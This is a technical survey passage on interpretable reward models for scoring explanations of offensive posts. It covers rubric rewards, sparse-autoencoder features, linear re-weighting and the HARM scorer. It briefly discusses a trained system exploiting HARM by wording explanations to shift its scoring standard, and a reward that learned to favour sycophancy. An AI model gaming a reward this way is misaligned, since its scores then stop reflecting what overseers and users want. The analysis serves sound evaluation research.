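A language model can measure properties that are hard to calculate, such as whether an explanation is clear or names the targeted group. In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025) had a language model choose the properties as well. They showed Gemini 1.5 Pro batches of answer pairs in which the preferred answer was known, and asked it what might explain the preferences. After merging duplicates, they had a list of concepts such as clarity, factuality and confidence.

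Gemini then compared the answers in each pair on every relevant concept. The value is 1 if the first answer fits the concept better, −1 if the second does, and 0 if they are equal. In another version, Gemini grades each answer from 1 to 7 and the value is the difference. A logistic regression turns the values x into a probability:

P(first answer preferred) = sigmoid(Σ (bⱼ + sⱼ) xⱼ)

Here bⱼ is the weight of concept j across all subjects, and sⱼ is an adjustment for one subject. For example, confidence might matter everywhere but more in legal advice. Training penalises large weights, which pushes many of them to zero and leaves fewer concepts to inspect. If a concept has a total weight of 0.1, one extra unit of it raises an option's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 52.5%.

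The researchers applied this to eight collections of preferences, including Reddit advice, programming questions and safety. They tried to predict the choices of twelve "preference mechanisms": people, two reward models and nine versions of LLM judges. The concept model predicted people's choices correctly about 66% of the time, as often as the best LLM judge tested. The two reward models agreed with people only about 58% of the time.

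The concepts predicted the judges' choices with 78% to 85% accuracy, but the reward models' choices with only about 70%. A readable list of concepts therefore only partly explains an existing reward model. The reward models may respond to properties that aren't on the list, or combine the listed ones in ways that a weighted sum can't reproduce.

It can still expose a problem with the preferences. Accuracy and factuality were among the most important concepts for GPT-4o, but got no weight in the model of human choices. Calderon and colleagues suggest that Reddit users reward answers that sound expert because they can't easily verify them. Readers of explanations could have the same difficulty. If they do, a scorer fitted to their choices will put little weight on accuracy, even if one of its signals measures accuracy well.

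To check the concept values, six people each annotated 400 of them. In 85% of cases, Gemini's annotations were at least as close to the majority as an individual person's. To test whether the weights reflect what a judge responds to, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write answers that followed the four concepts with the largest weights for that judge, then compared them with ordinary answers. When the judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro, the answers written to these concepts won 85.9% of comparisons, counting ties as half, while answers written to four random concepts won 65.1%. For the QRM reward model, the figures were 55.1% and 44.1%. These results are evidence that the weights reflect what judges respond to, but they don't prove that each concept has a separate effect, because writing to satisfy one can change others.

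A researcher can also write the questions first instead of finding them in preference data. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, began with the document in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn it into 329 rubric items, each with a definition, a grading scale and notes for the grader. Then they revised the items to meet four requirements:

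- The rubric covers all the behaviour that matters.
- Each item describes one behaviour.
- A higher score always means more of that behaviour.
- The grader has enough information to judge it.

These requirements would also improve a rubric for explanations. The question "Is the explanation specific and accurate?" combines two properties, so a specific but false explanation has no obvious grade. A better rubric has separate items for whether the explanation names a group, whether the post targets that group, and whether the joke relies on the belief that the explanation describes. Gaebler and colleagues made a similar change when they split an item on political balance into one for left-wing arguments and one for right-wing arguments. The single item couldn't distinguish a response that argued both sides from one that argued neither.

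Some properties can't be judged from the text alone. Agreement with a user could be flattery or an honest opinion, so for the sycophancy item the grader first removes the user's opinion from the prompt and gets a new answer. If the judgement changes, the original was probably sycophantic. A faithfulness signal could similarly use the classifier's decisions on altered posts.

Gaebler and colleagues used 89 of the 329 items, mainly those whose scores varied enough. In at least one experiment, an item's scores had to vary at least as much as answers to a yes-or-no question that are "yes" 10% of the time. They then fitted a weight to each item so that the weighted sum reproduced a language model's rankings of the responses.

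The weight on sycophancy was plainly wrong when Gemma was the grader and ranker. It was positive, even though Gemma had ranked the responses by a document that discourages sycophancy. A single-score reward model could have learned the same preference without anyone noticing, but the researchers could see this weight and replace it with a penalty. Models trained on the corrected reward rated the same text more consistently, regardless of whether the user claimed to like or dislike it.

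In another experiment, the researchers altered preference labels for job recommendations so that more of them favoured gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned this bias and passed it on to the language models trained with them, but the rubric-based reward passed on very little. Its discrimination item measured whether a person's gender changed the recommendation, not whether the change followed a stereotype, so the reward couldn't directly favour stereotyped recommendations. For the same reason, a rubric can't reward a good property that its items don't cover.

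Rubric signals depend heavily on the grader. A language model that misreads the computer joke will misjudge whether an explanation names the right stereotype, however carefully the question is worded. When researchers have human notes on the post, they can include them in the grading prompt. A moderator handling new posts usually won't have notes, so the signal also needs testing without them.

The other drawback is the number of judgements required. Asking 20 questions about every explanation in SBIC-Explain would take about 7.4 million judgements. A model can answer several questions in one call, but its answer to one may then influence its answer to the next. The workload is much easier to accept when choosing between a handful of explanations.

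### Features inside a reward model

Rubrics require a person or a language model to think of the right questions. A sparse autoencoder is instead used to find properties that a model already represents. It is a small network that converts the model's internal numbers into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any given text. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea.

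Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, used this method to build a reward model called SARM. They took the internal representation x from the middle layer of a Llama model and calculated

z = TopK(W(x − b))

where W and b are learned parameters, z is the list of features, and TopK sets all but the largest K values to zero. A second set of parameters reconstructs x from z, and training minimises the error. For a representation of 4,096 numbers, their settings give 65,536 features, with at most 192 active at once. They trained the autoencoder on 50 million pieces of web text, using only the last token of each sentence so that the features would describe whole sentences instead of single words.

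Next, they removed the upper half of the Llama model and trained a weight for each feature on 80,000 preference pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss. The score is

r = Σ zᵢwᵢ

so each active feature adds or subtracts a definite amount. Unlike ArmoRM, SARM doesn't need anyone to rate helpfulness, safety and other attributes separately.

On RewardBench 2, the largest SARM outperformed ArmoRM, but the smaller ones didn't:

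| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| SARM, 4.3 billion parameters | 73.6 |
| The same, with the autoencoder trained on single tokens | 71.5 |
| The same, with a random layer in place of the autoencoder | 68.4 |
| ArmoRM | 66.5 |
| SARM, 2.7 billion parameters | 64.2 |
| SARM, 2.0 billion parameters | 62.5 |

Training the autoencoder helped, since a random layer of the same size scored 5.2 points lower. Zhang and colleagues report that SARM's 73.6 is the highest score in their comparison, but they left out some stronger models, including QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which scores about three points higher. Still, SARM is much smaller than QRM, so its interpretable features don't seem to have reduced its accuracy much.

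The features come without labels, so the researchers collected texts that activated each one and had GPT-4o describe what the texts had in common. One feature, labelled "derogatory and offensive", has a negative weight. Another, labelled "ethical considerations", has a positive weight, but one of its three printed examples is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", which is polite but not about ethics.

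The feature labelled "profanity" is especially relevant to explanations of offensive posts. Its two printed examples describe a robot that swears a lot and a person who decides to stop cussing, but neither contains a swear word. If this is typical, the feature responds to the topic of swearing as well as to swearing itself, so lowering its weight could also lower the scores of accurate explanations. Two examples are too few to confirm this, but they show why a label needs testing on new texts. For instance, a researcher could write 50 sentences that use an insult and 50 that explain why it is insulting, then check which activate the feature.

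Adjusting a feature is simple, because changing its weight can't affect the score of a text in which the feature is inactive. Zhang and colleagues selected the feature most closely associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, the scores of good answers to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all other scores barely changed. This shows that the feature affects the intended texts. But the paper grouped bad safety answers with answers on every other subject, and it doesn't report whether the change put more pairs in the right order.

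The method also takes a lot of work to set up. Someone has to train the autoencoder, train the reward model and label thousands of features, then repeat all of this for any other base model. After setup, scoring takes little compute, because each text needs only one pass through half a language model. The main uncertainty is whether the needed feature exists. An autoencoder trained on general web text may have a feature for offensive language but none for a joke that relies on a stereotype without stating it.

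### Does the signal differ between the two texts?

| Source | Cost | How to check the meaning | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model attributes | one pass per text | compare with people's ratings of explanations | the name describes ratings of chat answers |
| Computed features | very low | inspect the calculation and test edited texts | the feature measures wording and misses its purpose |
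| Rubric questions | one or more language-model calls per text | compare the answers with expert ones | the grader misunderstands the post |
| Autoencoder features | expensive setup, then one pass per text | test whether new examples activate the feature | the label is wrong or the feature doesn't exist |

Cost and accuracy on general benchmarks matter less than whether a signal differs between the texts in a pair. The earlier invented explanations of the computer joke show why. A names the right beliefs about Black people, B mentions only "a group of people", and C names beliefs about old people. Here is a fourth explanation, also 17 words long:

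- D: "The joke relies on the beliefs that Black people are loud and that they do not listen."

| Pair | Length | Names a group | Names the right group | Names the right beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | same | differs | differs | differs |
| A and C | same | same | differs | differs |
| A and D | same | same | same | differs |

A scorer with only the first three signals gives A and D the same score, because each signal has the same value for both. Changing the weights in the sum or using a more complicated formula with the same signals can't separate them. The scorer needs a signal for whether the named beliefs are the ones the joke relies on.

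This test is stricter than the one Gaebler and colleagues used, which asks whether a signal varies across a whole data set. For example, a signal for whether a post is about religion might vary a great deal between posts, but it would be the same for every explanation of one post. It would pass their filter but, in a weighted sum, would not affect the ranking of that post's explanations.

ArmoRM's attributes and most autoencoder scores have many decimal places, so they will nearly always differ slightly between A and D. To test whether they differ in a consistent direction, a researcher can collect 100 pairs like A and D, where one text has the wrong beliefs, and count how often each signal is higher for the correct text. A signal that is higher for the correct text about half the time may still help in combination with others, as the refusal example showed, but a signal that is the same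 for both texts in every pair can be dropped.

If no signal or combination of signals does better than chance on new pairs of this kind, fitting more weights won't help. The obvious signal to add then is a rubric question such as "Does the joke rely on the beliefs named in the explanation?" If the language model answering it also does no better than chance, people who know the stereotype have to make the judgement.

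## Fitting the signals to task preferences

If the signals differ between good and bad explanations, a researcher can learn the signals' weights from ranked pairs of explanations. The simplest method gives each signal one weight and adjusts the weights until the better explanation in each pair tends to score higher.

### Two steps of linear re-weighting

Suppose a scorer uses three signals, and its general weights favour safety:

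| | Coherence | Complexity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| General weights | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Vague explanation A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Specific explanation B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B minus A | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

The scores are

A: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.75
B: 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.51

so B's margin is −0.24. Now a person marks B as the better explanation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the scorer had given that choice a probability of sigmoid(−0.24), or 0.44. One training step changes each weight by this rule:

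new weight = old weight + step size × (1 − probability) × (B's signal − A's signal)

With a step size of 1, the middle factor is 0.56, and the new weights are

coherence: 0.3 + 0.56 × 0.1 = 0.356
complexity: 0.1 + 0.56 × 0.3 = 0.268
safety: 0.6 − 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.320

B still trails, but only by 0.044. The scorer now gives B a probability of 0.489, so the factor in the second step is 0.511. That step puts B ahead:

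| Step | Coherence | Complexity | Safety | Score of A | Score of B | B's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.510 | −0.240 |
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.268 | 0.320 | 0.582 | 0.538 | −0.044 |
| 2 | 0.407 | 0.421 | 0.065 | 0.429 | 0.564 | 0.135 |

The final weights are about (0.41, 0.42, 0.06). They no longer add up to 1, but only the order of the scores matters. The signals haven't changed, so B is still the less safe text according to the safety signal. If a signal has the same value for both texts, its difference is zero and its weight doesn't change.

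A third step would lower the safety weight to −0.17, and the scorer would start to reward unsafe wording. Training on this pair alone would never converge, because the loss keeps falling as B's margin grows. Other pairs should prevent this. For example, if people also prefer a clean explanation to one that adds a gratuitous slur, training on that pair raises the safety weight again. A penalty on large weights also helps, especially when there are few pairs.

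The size of a weight depends on the units of its signal. One extra word and one extra point of coherence on a scale from 0 to 1 are very different changes, so researchers usually rescale every signal to have the same spread before fitting.

Similar signals make individual weights hard to interpret. If two signals always have equal values, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same total score as weights of 5 and −4. ArmoRM has two attributes called helpfulness, from different data sets, so a negative weight on one wouldn't necessarily mean that readers dislike helpful explanations.

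### Fourteen weights against a fine-tuned model

*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of linear scorer for chat answers. A language model rates each answer on 13 properties, such as factuality, readability and bias, and the answer's length is the 14th. Logistic regression on the differences in these properties between two answers then gives 14 weights. This is the same model as in the example above, fitted to thousands of pairs.

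The linear scorer was compared with an ordinary reward model, made by fine-tuning the same language model, Flan-T5-XL, on the same preference data. Each scorer picked the best of 16 answers, and a separate model, Claude 2, compared that answer with one picked at random. On HH-RLHF, the linear scorer's picks won 74.2% of the time and the fine-tuned model's picks won 58.8%. On a second collection of questions, SHP, the figures were 58.0% and 56.4%, too close to separate given the margins of error.

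The linear scorer was also more stable. Go and colleagues fitted each kind of scorer twice, on separate sets of 10,000 examples. When one copy picked the best of up to 256 answers, the two linear copies still gave the chosen answers similar scores, while the fine-tuned copies' scores diverged. The linear scorer has 14 numbers to fit, so it has little capacity to learn chance patterns in its training sample.

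Flan-T5-XL is an old model with 3 billion parameters, and the experiment used a language model instead of human judges. Such a judge may favor the properties that another language model was prompted to rate. The experiment is still a good reason to try a linear scorer before anything larger.

### How HARM computes a score

Vecchi and colleagues expected explanations of offensive posts to need different criteria from explanations of harmless ones. HARM therefore uses two small scoring formulas, called experts, and a rule for mixing them, rather than a single set of weights.

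The input is v, the list of 19 attribute scores that ArmoRM gives an explanation when the post is in the prompt. ArmoRM stays frozen, so the researcher can compute the scores once for each explanation, store them, and fit as many formulas to them as she likes without rerunning the model.

Each expert first decides how much of each attribute to let through:

g = sigmoid(Gv) ⊙ v

G is a 19 × 19 table of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item. The sigmoid gives a value between 0 and 1 for each attribute, so the gate can shrink an attribute's value but can't change its sign. Every gate value depends on all 19 attributes, so an expert could, for instance, give safety less weight when complexity is high.

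The expert then takes a weighted sum of what is left:

s = a · g

Here a is a list of 19 learned weights, which can be negative. The two experts have their own G and a, and they produce the scores s₁ (non-offensive) and s₂ (offensive). A third set of weights, M, sets the mix:

(p₁, p₂) = softmax(Mv)

The softmax turns two numbers into two positive shares that add up to 1. The final score is

R = β(p₁s₁ + p₂s₂)

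where β is a learned scale. As long as β is positive, it doesn't affect the ranking of two explanations, but it does affect the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the choice.

An invented case with two attributes shows the steps. Say an explanation has a complexity of 0.6 and a safety of 0.4:

| | Non-offensive expert | Offensive expert |
|---|---|---|
| Gate values for complexity and safety | 0.3, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.2 |
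| Attributes after the gate | 0.18, 0.32 | 0.54, 0.08 |
| Scoring weights | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Expert's score | 0.50 | 1.16 |
| Share in the mix | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The mixed score is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 1.16 = 1.028, and multiplying it by the scale of 25 gives 25.7. If the shares were equal, the result would be 20.75.

### The explanation affects its own standard

HARM computes the experts' shares, p₁ and p₂, from the attributes of the explanation. It doesn't first classify the post as offensive or not, though the experts' names might give that impression. The post affects the shares only indirectly, because it is in the prompt when ArmoRM scores the explanation. Two explanations of the same post can therefore get different mixes of experts. ArmoRM's own gate uses only the prompt, so it would give both explanations the same attribute weights.

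The results confirm that the explanation affects the offensive expert's share. On the test posts, this share correlated with the post's offensiveness at 0.59 for Tier 1 explanations, 0.78 for Tier 2 and 0.82 for Tier 3. The posts are the same at every tier, so a rule based on the post alone would have given the same correlation each time. The correlation probably rises because the writing model knew the annotators' verdict in Tiers 2 and 3, and its explanation usually repeats it.

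HARM may score Gemma's Tier 1 explanation of the computer joke, which calls the joke inoffensive, mainly by the standard for harmless posts, and the Tier 3 explanation mainly by the standard for offensive ones. Training on pairs can compensate for this, since the loss compares the final scores. But an explanation that wrongly calls a post harmless still has some influence over which standard it is scored by, and a system trained to write high-scoring explanations might learn to exploit that. Computing the mix of standards from the post alone would prevent this, but Vecchi and colleagues don't test that version.

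### Counting the parameters

HARM has 841 learnable parameters, which is tiny next to the 8 billion in ArmoRM. The printed equations account for only 799 of them. The rest fit if every weighted sum also has a bias, a constant that the model adds to the result:

| Part | Weights | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two gates | 2 × 19 × 19 = 722 | 2 × 19 = 38 | 760 |
| Two scoring formulas | 2 × 19 = 38 | 2 | 40 |
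| Mixing | 2 × 19 = 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Scale | 1 | – | 1 |
| All | 799 | 42 | 841 |

The same assumption explains the sizes of the two simpler models in the study. The linear model has 21 parameters, which would be 19 weights, a bias and a scale. The bias cancels when two scores are subtracted, and the scale only changes how far apart the scores are, so the ranking depends only on the 19 weights. The other model is a small neural network with 71,170 parameters, a count that matches two hidden layers of 256 units each.

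### Pairs and losses

For training, Vecchi and colleagues paired explanations that the same model wrote for the same post, so that differences in style between models such as Gemma and Qwen couldn't determine the outcome of a comparison. They assumed the same tier order as in the earlier test. Each writing model therefore gives three pairs for an offensive post and two for a non-offensive post, where Tiers 2 and 3 count as equal.

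The four models' explanations form 123,596 sets of three. If half of these sets concern offensive posts, the rules give about 309,000 pairs, including those held out for testing.

Each of the five kinds of pair has its own Bradley–Terry loss. A sixth loss trains the mixing rule directly by penalising the squared difference between its output and the annotators' offensiveness rating for the post. The total loss is a weighted sum of the six, so a researcher can give any kind of pair more weight or exclude it with a weight of zero. HARM needs the offensiveness ratings only for the sixth loss and for sorting the pairs, so it can score a new explanation without a rating for the post.

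In a version without the sixth loss, the mixing rule still learned most of the distinction between the two kinds of post from the ranked pairs alone. Its correlations were 0.48, 0.68 and 0.73 at the three tiers.

### Results on the three tiers

On the test set, HARM scores Tier 2 above Tier 1 in 73% of pairs, Tier 3 above Tier 1 in 87%, and Tier 3 above Tier 2 in 79%. The corresponding figures for ArmoRM are 62%, 49% and 28%. HARM's only input is ArmoRM's attribute scores, so those scores must contain much of what separates the tiers, and ArmoRM's poor results came in large part from how it combined them.

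HARM scores Gemma's three explanations of the computer joke 16.80, 14.55 and 25.73. The explanation that names the stereotypes now scores highest by a wide margin, but HARM still ranks Tier 1 above Tier 2. This error is forgivable because Gemma's Tier 2 explanation gave a made-up reason.

These accuracies measure agreement with the tiers, which people themselves follow only loosely.

To compare HARM with simpler formulas, the researchers used tenfold cross-validation. They divided the training data into ten parts, trained each model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. The table gives the average accuracy:

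| | ArmoRM | Linear | Neural network | HARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable parameters | – | 21 | 71,170 | 841 |
| Offensive, Tier 2 over Tier 1 | 0.551 | 0.669 | 0.649 | 0.643 |
| Offensive, Tier 3 over Tier 1 | 0.344 | 0.819 | 0.858 | 0.869 |
| Offensive, Tier 3 over Tier 2 | 0.282 | 0.731 | 0.793 | 0.807 |
| Non-offensive, Tier 2 over Tier 1 | 0.682 | 0.722 | 0.791 | 0.803 |
| Non-offensive, Tier 3 over Tier 1 | 0.638 | 0.798 | 0.859 | 0.870 |
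| Overall mean | 0.524 | 0.749 | 0.795 | 0.804 |

HARM improves on ArmoRM by 0.280 and the linear model improves on it by 0.225, so the linear model achieves about 80% of HARM's gain with 21 parameters. This percentage is approximate because ArmoRM's score of 0.524 matches its result on the separate test set and probably doesn't come from the same ten parts as the other two scores.

On offensive posts, mean accuracy rises from 0.392 to 0.740 with the linear model and to 0.773 with HARM, so the linear model achieves about 91% of HARM's gain. On non-offensive posts, it rises from 0.660 to 0.760 with the linear model and to 0.836 with HARM, so the linear model achieves only 57% of the gain. ArmoRM's serious failure was on offensive posts, and simply changing the weights corrects most of it, while the two experts help mainly on non-offensive posts.

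A plausible reason is that a good explanation of an offensive post has to describe something ugly, while a good explanation of a harmless post shouldn't. A linear model has a single weight for each attribute, so it must compromise between the two kinds of post, whereas HARM can treat them separately. However, the linear model does slightly better than HARM on one comparison, Tier 2 against Tier 1 for offensive posts.

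The neural network has 85 times as many parameters as HARM and does a little worse. Vecchi and colleagues also varied the width of its layers from 128 to 2,048 units, this time training on all three tiers. Mean accuracy was between 0.70 and 0.71 at every width, but individual runs with the same width ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8. With only one run per width, one width could easily have looked best by chance.

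Supervising the mixing rule made no clear difference. The version with the sixth loss averaged 0.804 and the version without it 0.803, and a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares sets of scores without assuming a bell-shaped distribution, gave a p-value of 0.58. The same test found differences between the linear model and all the others, and between the neural network and both versions of HARM, with p-values that round to zero. Those p-values are probably too small, because the ten training sets overlap heavily, so the ten scores aren't independent.

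The paper also doesn't specify whether all explanations of a post stayed in the same part. If they didn't, a model could train on Gemma's explanations of a joke and be tested on Qwen's explanations of the same joke. HARM scored 0.804 in cross-validation and 0.807 on the official test set, so this overlap can't have inflated the cross-validation result much. It could matter more with a few hundred pairs instead of hundreds of thousands, but splitting the data by post easily prevents it.

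### Clearly different pairs

The choice of pairs made more difference than the choice between HARM and the neural network. All four models in this table have HARM's design, and they differ only in the tiers they trained on:

| Training pairs | Tier 2 over 1 | Tier 3 over 1 | Tier 3 over 2 | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | 0.779 | 0.745 | 0.454 | 0.721 |
| Tiers 1 and 3 | 0.729 | 0.868 | 0.792 | 0.807 |
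| Tiers 2 and 3 | 0.495 | 0.763 | 0.860 | 0.655 |
| All tiers | 0.689 | 0.849 | 0.808 | 0.775 |

Training on Tiers 1 and 3 uses only about 40% of the pairs, yet it gives a better mean than training on all of them. Vecchi and colleagues say this is because the two tiers differ most, so their pairs give the clearest signal. The human rankings partly support this explanation. People didn't prefer Tier 2 to Tier 1 on offensive posts, so labels that always favour Tier 2 there mostly add noise.

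This model did poorly on Tiers 2 and 3 because it never trained on comparisons between explanations of a non-offensive post. The pair rules produce none for these posts. This is a simpler cause than weak contrast.

The mean also hides a trade-off. It gives the two kinds of post about equal weight, and only offensive posts have a comparison of Tier 3 with Tier 2, so that comparison makes up only about a sixth of the mean. ArmoRM did worst on this comparison. The model trained only on Tiers 2 and 3 does best on it, with 0.860, and the model trained on all tiers does slightly better than the one trained on Tiers 1 and 3 (0.808 against 0.792). Pairs that differ clearly are a good default for learning a general direction. But if the scorer will mostly choose between two competent explanations, its training data should include some pairs of competent explanations, with labels from people who agreed.

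Training on explanations written by several models also helped. With Tiers 1 and 3, training on explanations from a single model gave means from 0.709 (Gemma) to 0.768 (Falcon), while training on explanations from all four gave 0.807. The combined set is four times as large, so variety may explain only part of the gain.

The researchers then searched for the best weights for the six losses, trying 0, 0.5 and 1 for each. The best combination reached an accuracy of 0.8061 and used only three of the losses: Tier 3 against Tier 1 for offensive posts, the same comparison for non-offensive posts, and the loss for the mixing rule. In a nearly identical combination, setting the weight of the mixing-rule loss to zero lowered the accuracy from 0.8056 to 0.8049. The combinations were ranked by test accuracy, so the top score is slightly inflated. The top ten are all within half a percentage point of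 each other.

To find which weights mattered most across the search, they trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict accuracy from the six weights. The weight on the comparison of Tiers 3 and 1 for non-offensive posts accounted for 0.685 of the total importance. Its share is this large because non-offensive posts make up about half of the overall mean and only one other ranking loss covers them, so the result doesn't show that these posts are more informative in general.

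An automatic method for balancing the losses did worse, reaching 0.787 at best. It learns a variance for each loss and, in its standard form, gives more weight to losses with a smaller variance. If the standard formula applies, the method put most weight on the mixing loss, which was nearly irrelevant in the other experiments, and gave it about six times the weight of the loss for Tier 3 against Tier 2. The paper interprets the numbers the other way round.

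### When to add capacity

It is sensible to fit the linear model first, look at its weights, and then test whether a larger formula does better on held-out pairs. One reason to start with the linear model is that it has a single signed weight for each attribute. To describe what HARM had learned, Vecchi and colleagues had to average gate weights and scoring weights into an importance measure. Coherence and complexity rank high on that measure for both kinds of post, but the actual effect of an attribute changes from one explanation to the next.

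The held-out set has to be large enough to justify switching from the linear model to HARM, whose advantage is 5.5 percentage points. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of pairs, the margin of error on the difference is about six points with 200 held-out pairs, so a real advantage of this size could easily go unnoticed. With 400 pairs, the margin is a little over four points.

*SparseRM* (2025) reports a similar limit for a different kind of signal. It builds a small reward model from selected sparse autoencoder features. Using more than 128 features brought little benefit or lowered accuracy, possibly because the extra ones were noisy or irrelevant.

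The 19 attributes may limit HARM's performance, since a neural network and a pair of gated experts combine them in quite different ways but both score near 0.80. The remaining errors could come from information the attributes leave out or from incorrect tier labels.

### Re-weighting or fine-tuning?

Full fine-tuning changes the language model itself, so the model can use anything in the text rather than only a fixed list of signals. Vecchi and colleagues don't report results for fine-tuning ArmoRM's 8 billion parameters on the same pairs, so their study doesn't show how much accuracy HARM loses by keeping them frozen.

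The closest published comparison is for chat preferences. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, train one language model with many output layers, called heads, each of which gives its own score. A few labelled pairs from the new task then decide how much each head counts:

weight of a head ∝ e^(−number of errors)

If one head makes one error on five pairs and another makes three, the first gets e², or about 7.4 times, the weight of the second. The heads don't have names, so this method gives up interpretability, but like HARM it adapts an existing model by changing how its outputs combine. The researchers tested it on the two parts of HH-RLHF, one where people chose the more helpful answer and one where they chose the more harmless:

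| | Accuracy on helpful pairs | Accuracy on harmless pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 68.0% | 52.2% |
| Heads weighted equally | 66.3% | 50.9% |
| Heads re-weighted for helpfulness | 68.4% | 51.2% |
| Heads re-weighted for harmlessness | 64.2% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on helpful pairs | 73.0% | 32.6% |
| Fine-tuned on harmless pairs | 32.1% | 73.3% |

When both methods are fitted to harmless pairs, re-weighting gains about seven points over equal weights on those pairs, and fine-tuning gains 22. But on helpful pairs, the fine-tuned model does much worse than guessing, while the re-weighted model loses only two points.

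That loss might not worry someone who needs a scorer only for explanations, but it would matter if her preference pairs covered only part of the task. For instance, a model fine-tuned only on offensive posts could learn to reward any explanation that finds a stereotype, even when the post is harmless.

The gap between the two methods may be smaller for ArmoRM's attributes. Lee and colleagues use only positive weights, so if every head shares a bias, no weighted combination of them can remove it. A linear model on named signals can assign negative weights, and that kind of flexibility raised accuracy on offensive posts from 0.392 to 0.740.

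The choice of method also depends on the number of labels and the starting model. In a small artificial classification task, Lee and colleagues found that re-weighting did better with few labelled examples, but fine-tuning did better as the number grew. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports 66% accuracy on HH-RLHF for a linear reward model and 62% for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2. GPT-2 is a weak model, so this isn't evidence against fine-tuning a current one, but it shows that training every parameter doesn't guarantee a better scorer.

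A team can tell which situation it is in by fitting the linear model to 100, 200 and then 400 pairs and testing each version on the same held-out posts. If accuracy is still rising at 400, more labels are worth buying. If it has levelled off well below the rate at which people agree with each other, more labels won't help that formula, and the team can next try a missing signal, a second expert or fine-tuning.

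## Checking what the adjusted score measures

An explanation's tier records how many human notes the writing model had in its prompt. HARM scores the Tier 3 explanation above the Tier 1 explanation of the same post in 87% of pairs, but people ranked Tier 3 higher in only 61% of their comparisons. The 87% therefore shows that HARM's scores are good at distinguishing explanations written with more notes, but not that they identify the explanations people find better.

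In all five comparisons between tiers, HARM chooses the higher tier 16 to 27 percentage points more often than people do. For Tier 3 against Tier 1 on offensive posts, ArmoRM is 26 points below the human rate and HARM is 27 points above it, so by this measure re-weighting reversed the direction of the error but left its size about the same.

Noise in the human rankings probably explains part of the gap. But if careful readers preferred Tier 3 in 87% of cases, about 70% of the rankings would have to be random to bring the rate down to 61%. That is unlikely, because the researchers had already discarded 257 of the 600 rankings as careless.

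Vecchi and colleagues call the tier comparisons a "diagnostic probe" rather than error-free ground truth. They warn that HARM may amplify the habits of SBIC's annotators, and they say that anyone who wants to deploy it should validate it further.

### Agreement on the same posts

The two percentages don't reveal how often HARM and people choose the same explanation. Imagine 100 posts where HARM prefers Tier 3 on 87 and people prefer it on 61. If all of the people's 61 are among HARM's 87, the two also agree on the 13 posts where HARM prefers Tier 1, which makes 74 agreements. If the overlap is as small as possible, they agree on only 48. Here is the same calculation for ArmoRM and for a rule that always chooses Tier 3:

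| | Prefers Tier 3 | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement if the choices are unrelated | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | 87% | 48% | 58% | 74% |
| ArmoRM | 49% | 10% | 50% | 88% |
| Always Tier 3 | 100% | 61% | 61% | 61% |

The published rates therefore don't rule out that ArmoRM agrees with people more often than HARM does. HARM probably agrees with people more on offensive posts, where ArmoRM usually chooses the lower tier. But HARM also has to outperform the baseline in the last row, which requires no judgement about the text.

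Vecchi and colleagues don't compare HARM's choices with people's choices on individual posts. They could do this with the 200 cases that people ranked, which HARM hasn't trained on because they come from the test set. The most informative cases are those where people preferred Tier 1. Suppose HARM also chose Tier 1 in 25% of these, but in only 5% of the cases where people preferred Tier 3. It would follow the tiers in 87% of all cases but agree with people in 68%, which is better than the rule. If it chose Tier 1 in 13% of both groups, its departures from the tiers would be unrelated to people's preferences.

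### What else could produce the 87%?

One of the paper's examples shows how a scorer can do well on the tiers and still rank a wrong explanation above a correct one. The post asks why paracetamol tablets are white and answers, "Because they work". Qwen's Tier 3 explanation correctly identifies the implied belief that Black people don't work. Its Tier 2 explanation claims that the joke implies people of African descent are white, which makes no sense. HARM gave the Tier 3 explanation 28.02 and the Tier 2 explanation 31.08. Both scored well above the Tier 1 explanation, which missed the racial meaning entirely and got 15.68.

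The muddled explanation presents the post as definitely offensive, is about ten words shorter than the correct one, and mentions a racial stereotype. HARM could be rewarding any of these properties. Vecchi and colleagues don't report experiments that separate them from explanatory fidelity, so the tests below are proposals.

**Certainty.** The prompts for Tiers 2 and 3 state whether people consider the post offensive, but the Tier 1 prompt leaves that judgment to the model, so Tier 1 explanations often hedge. HARM's scores may reflect this difference. On offensive posts, people preferred Tier 2 to Tier 1 in 48% of comparisons, but HARM scored Tier 2 higher in 64%.

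A simple test is to change "is offensive" to "may be offensive" in a few hundred explanations and see how far the scores fall. In a harder test, the writing model would explain each post twice, once after being told that the post is offensive and once after being told that it isn't. Both explanations should sound certain, but only one would be right. The test needs both offensive and harmless posts, because a scorer that rewards any accusation of offensiveness would pass if every post were offensive.

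HARM could also be rewarding a correct verdict regardless of the reasons given for it. To check this, a researcher can keep only the pairs where the Tier 1 explanation reached the annotators' verdict. If HARM's accuracy on those pairs falls to near 50%, its scores mostly reflected the verdict.

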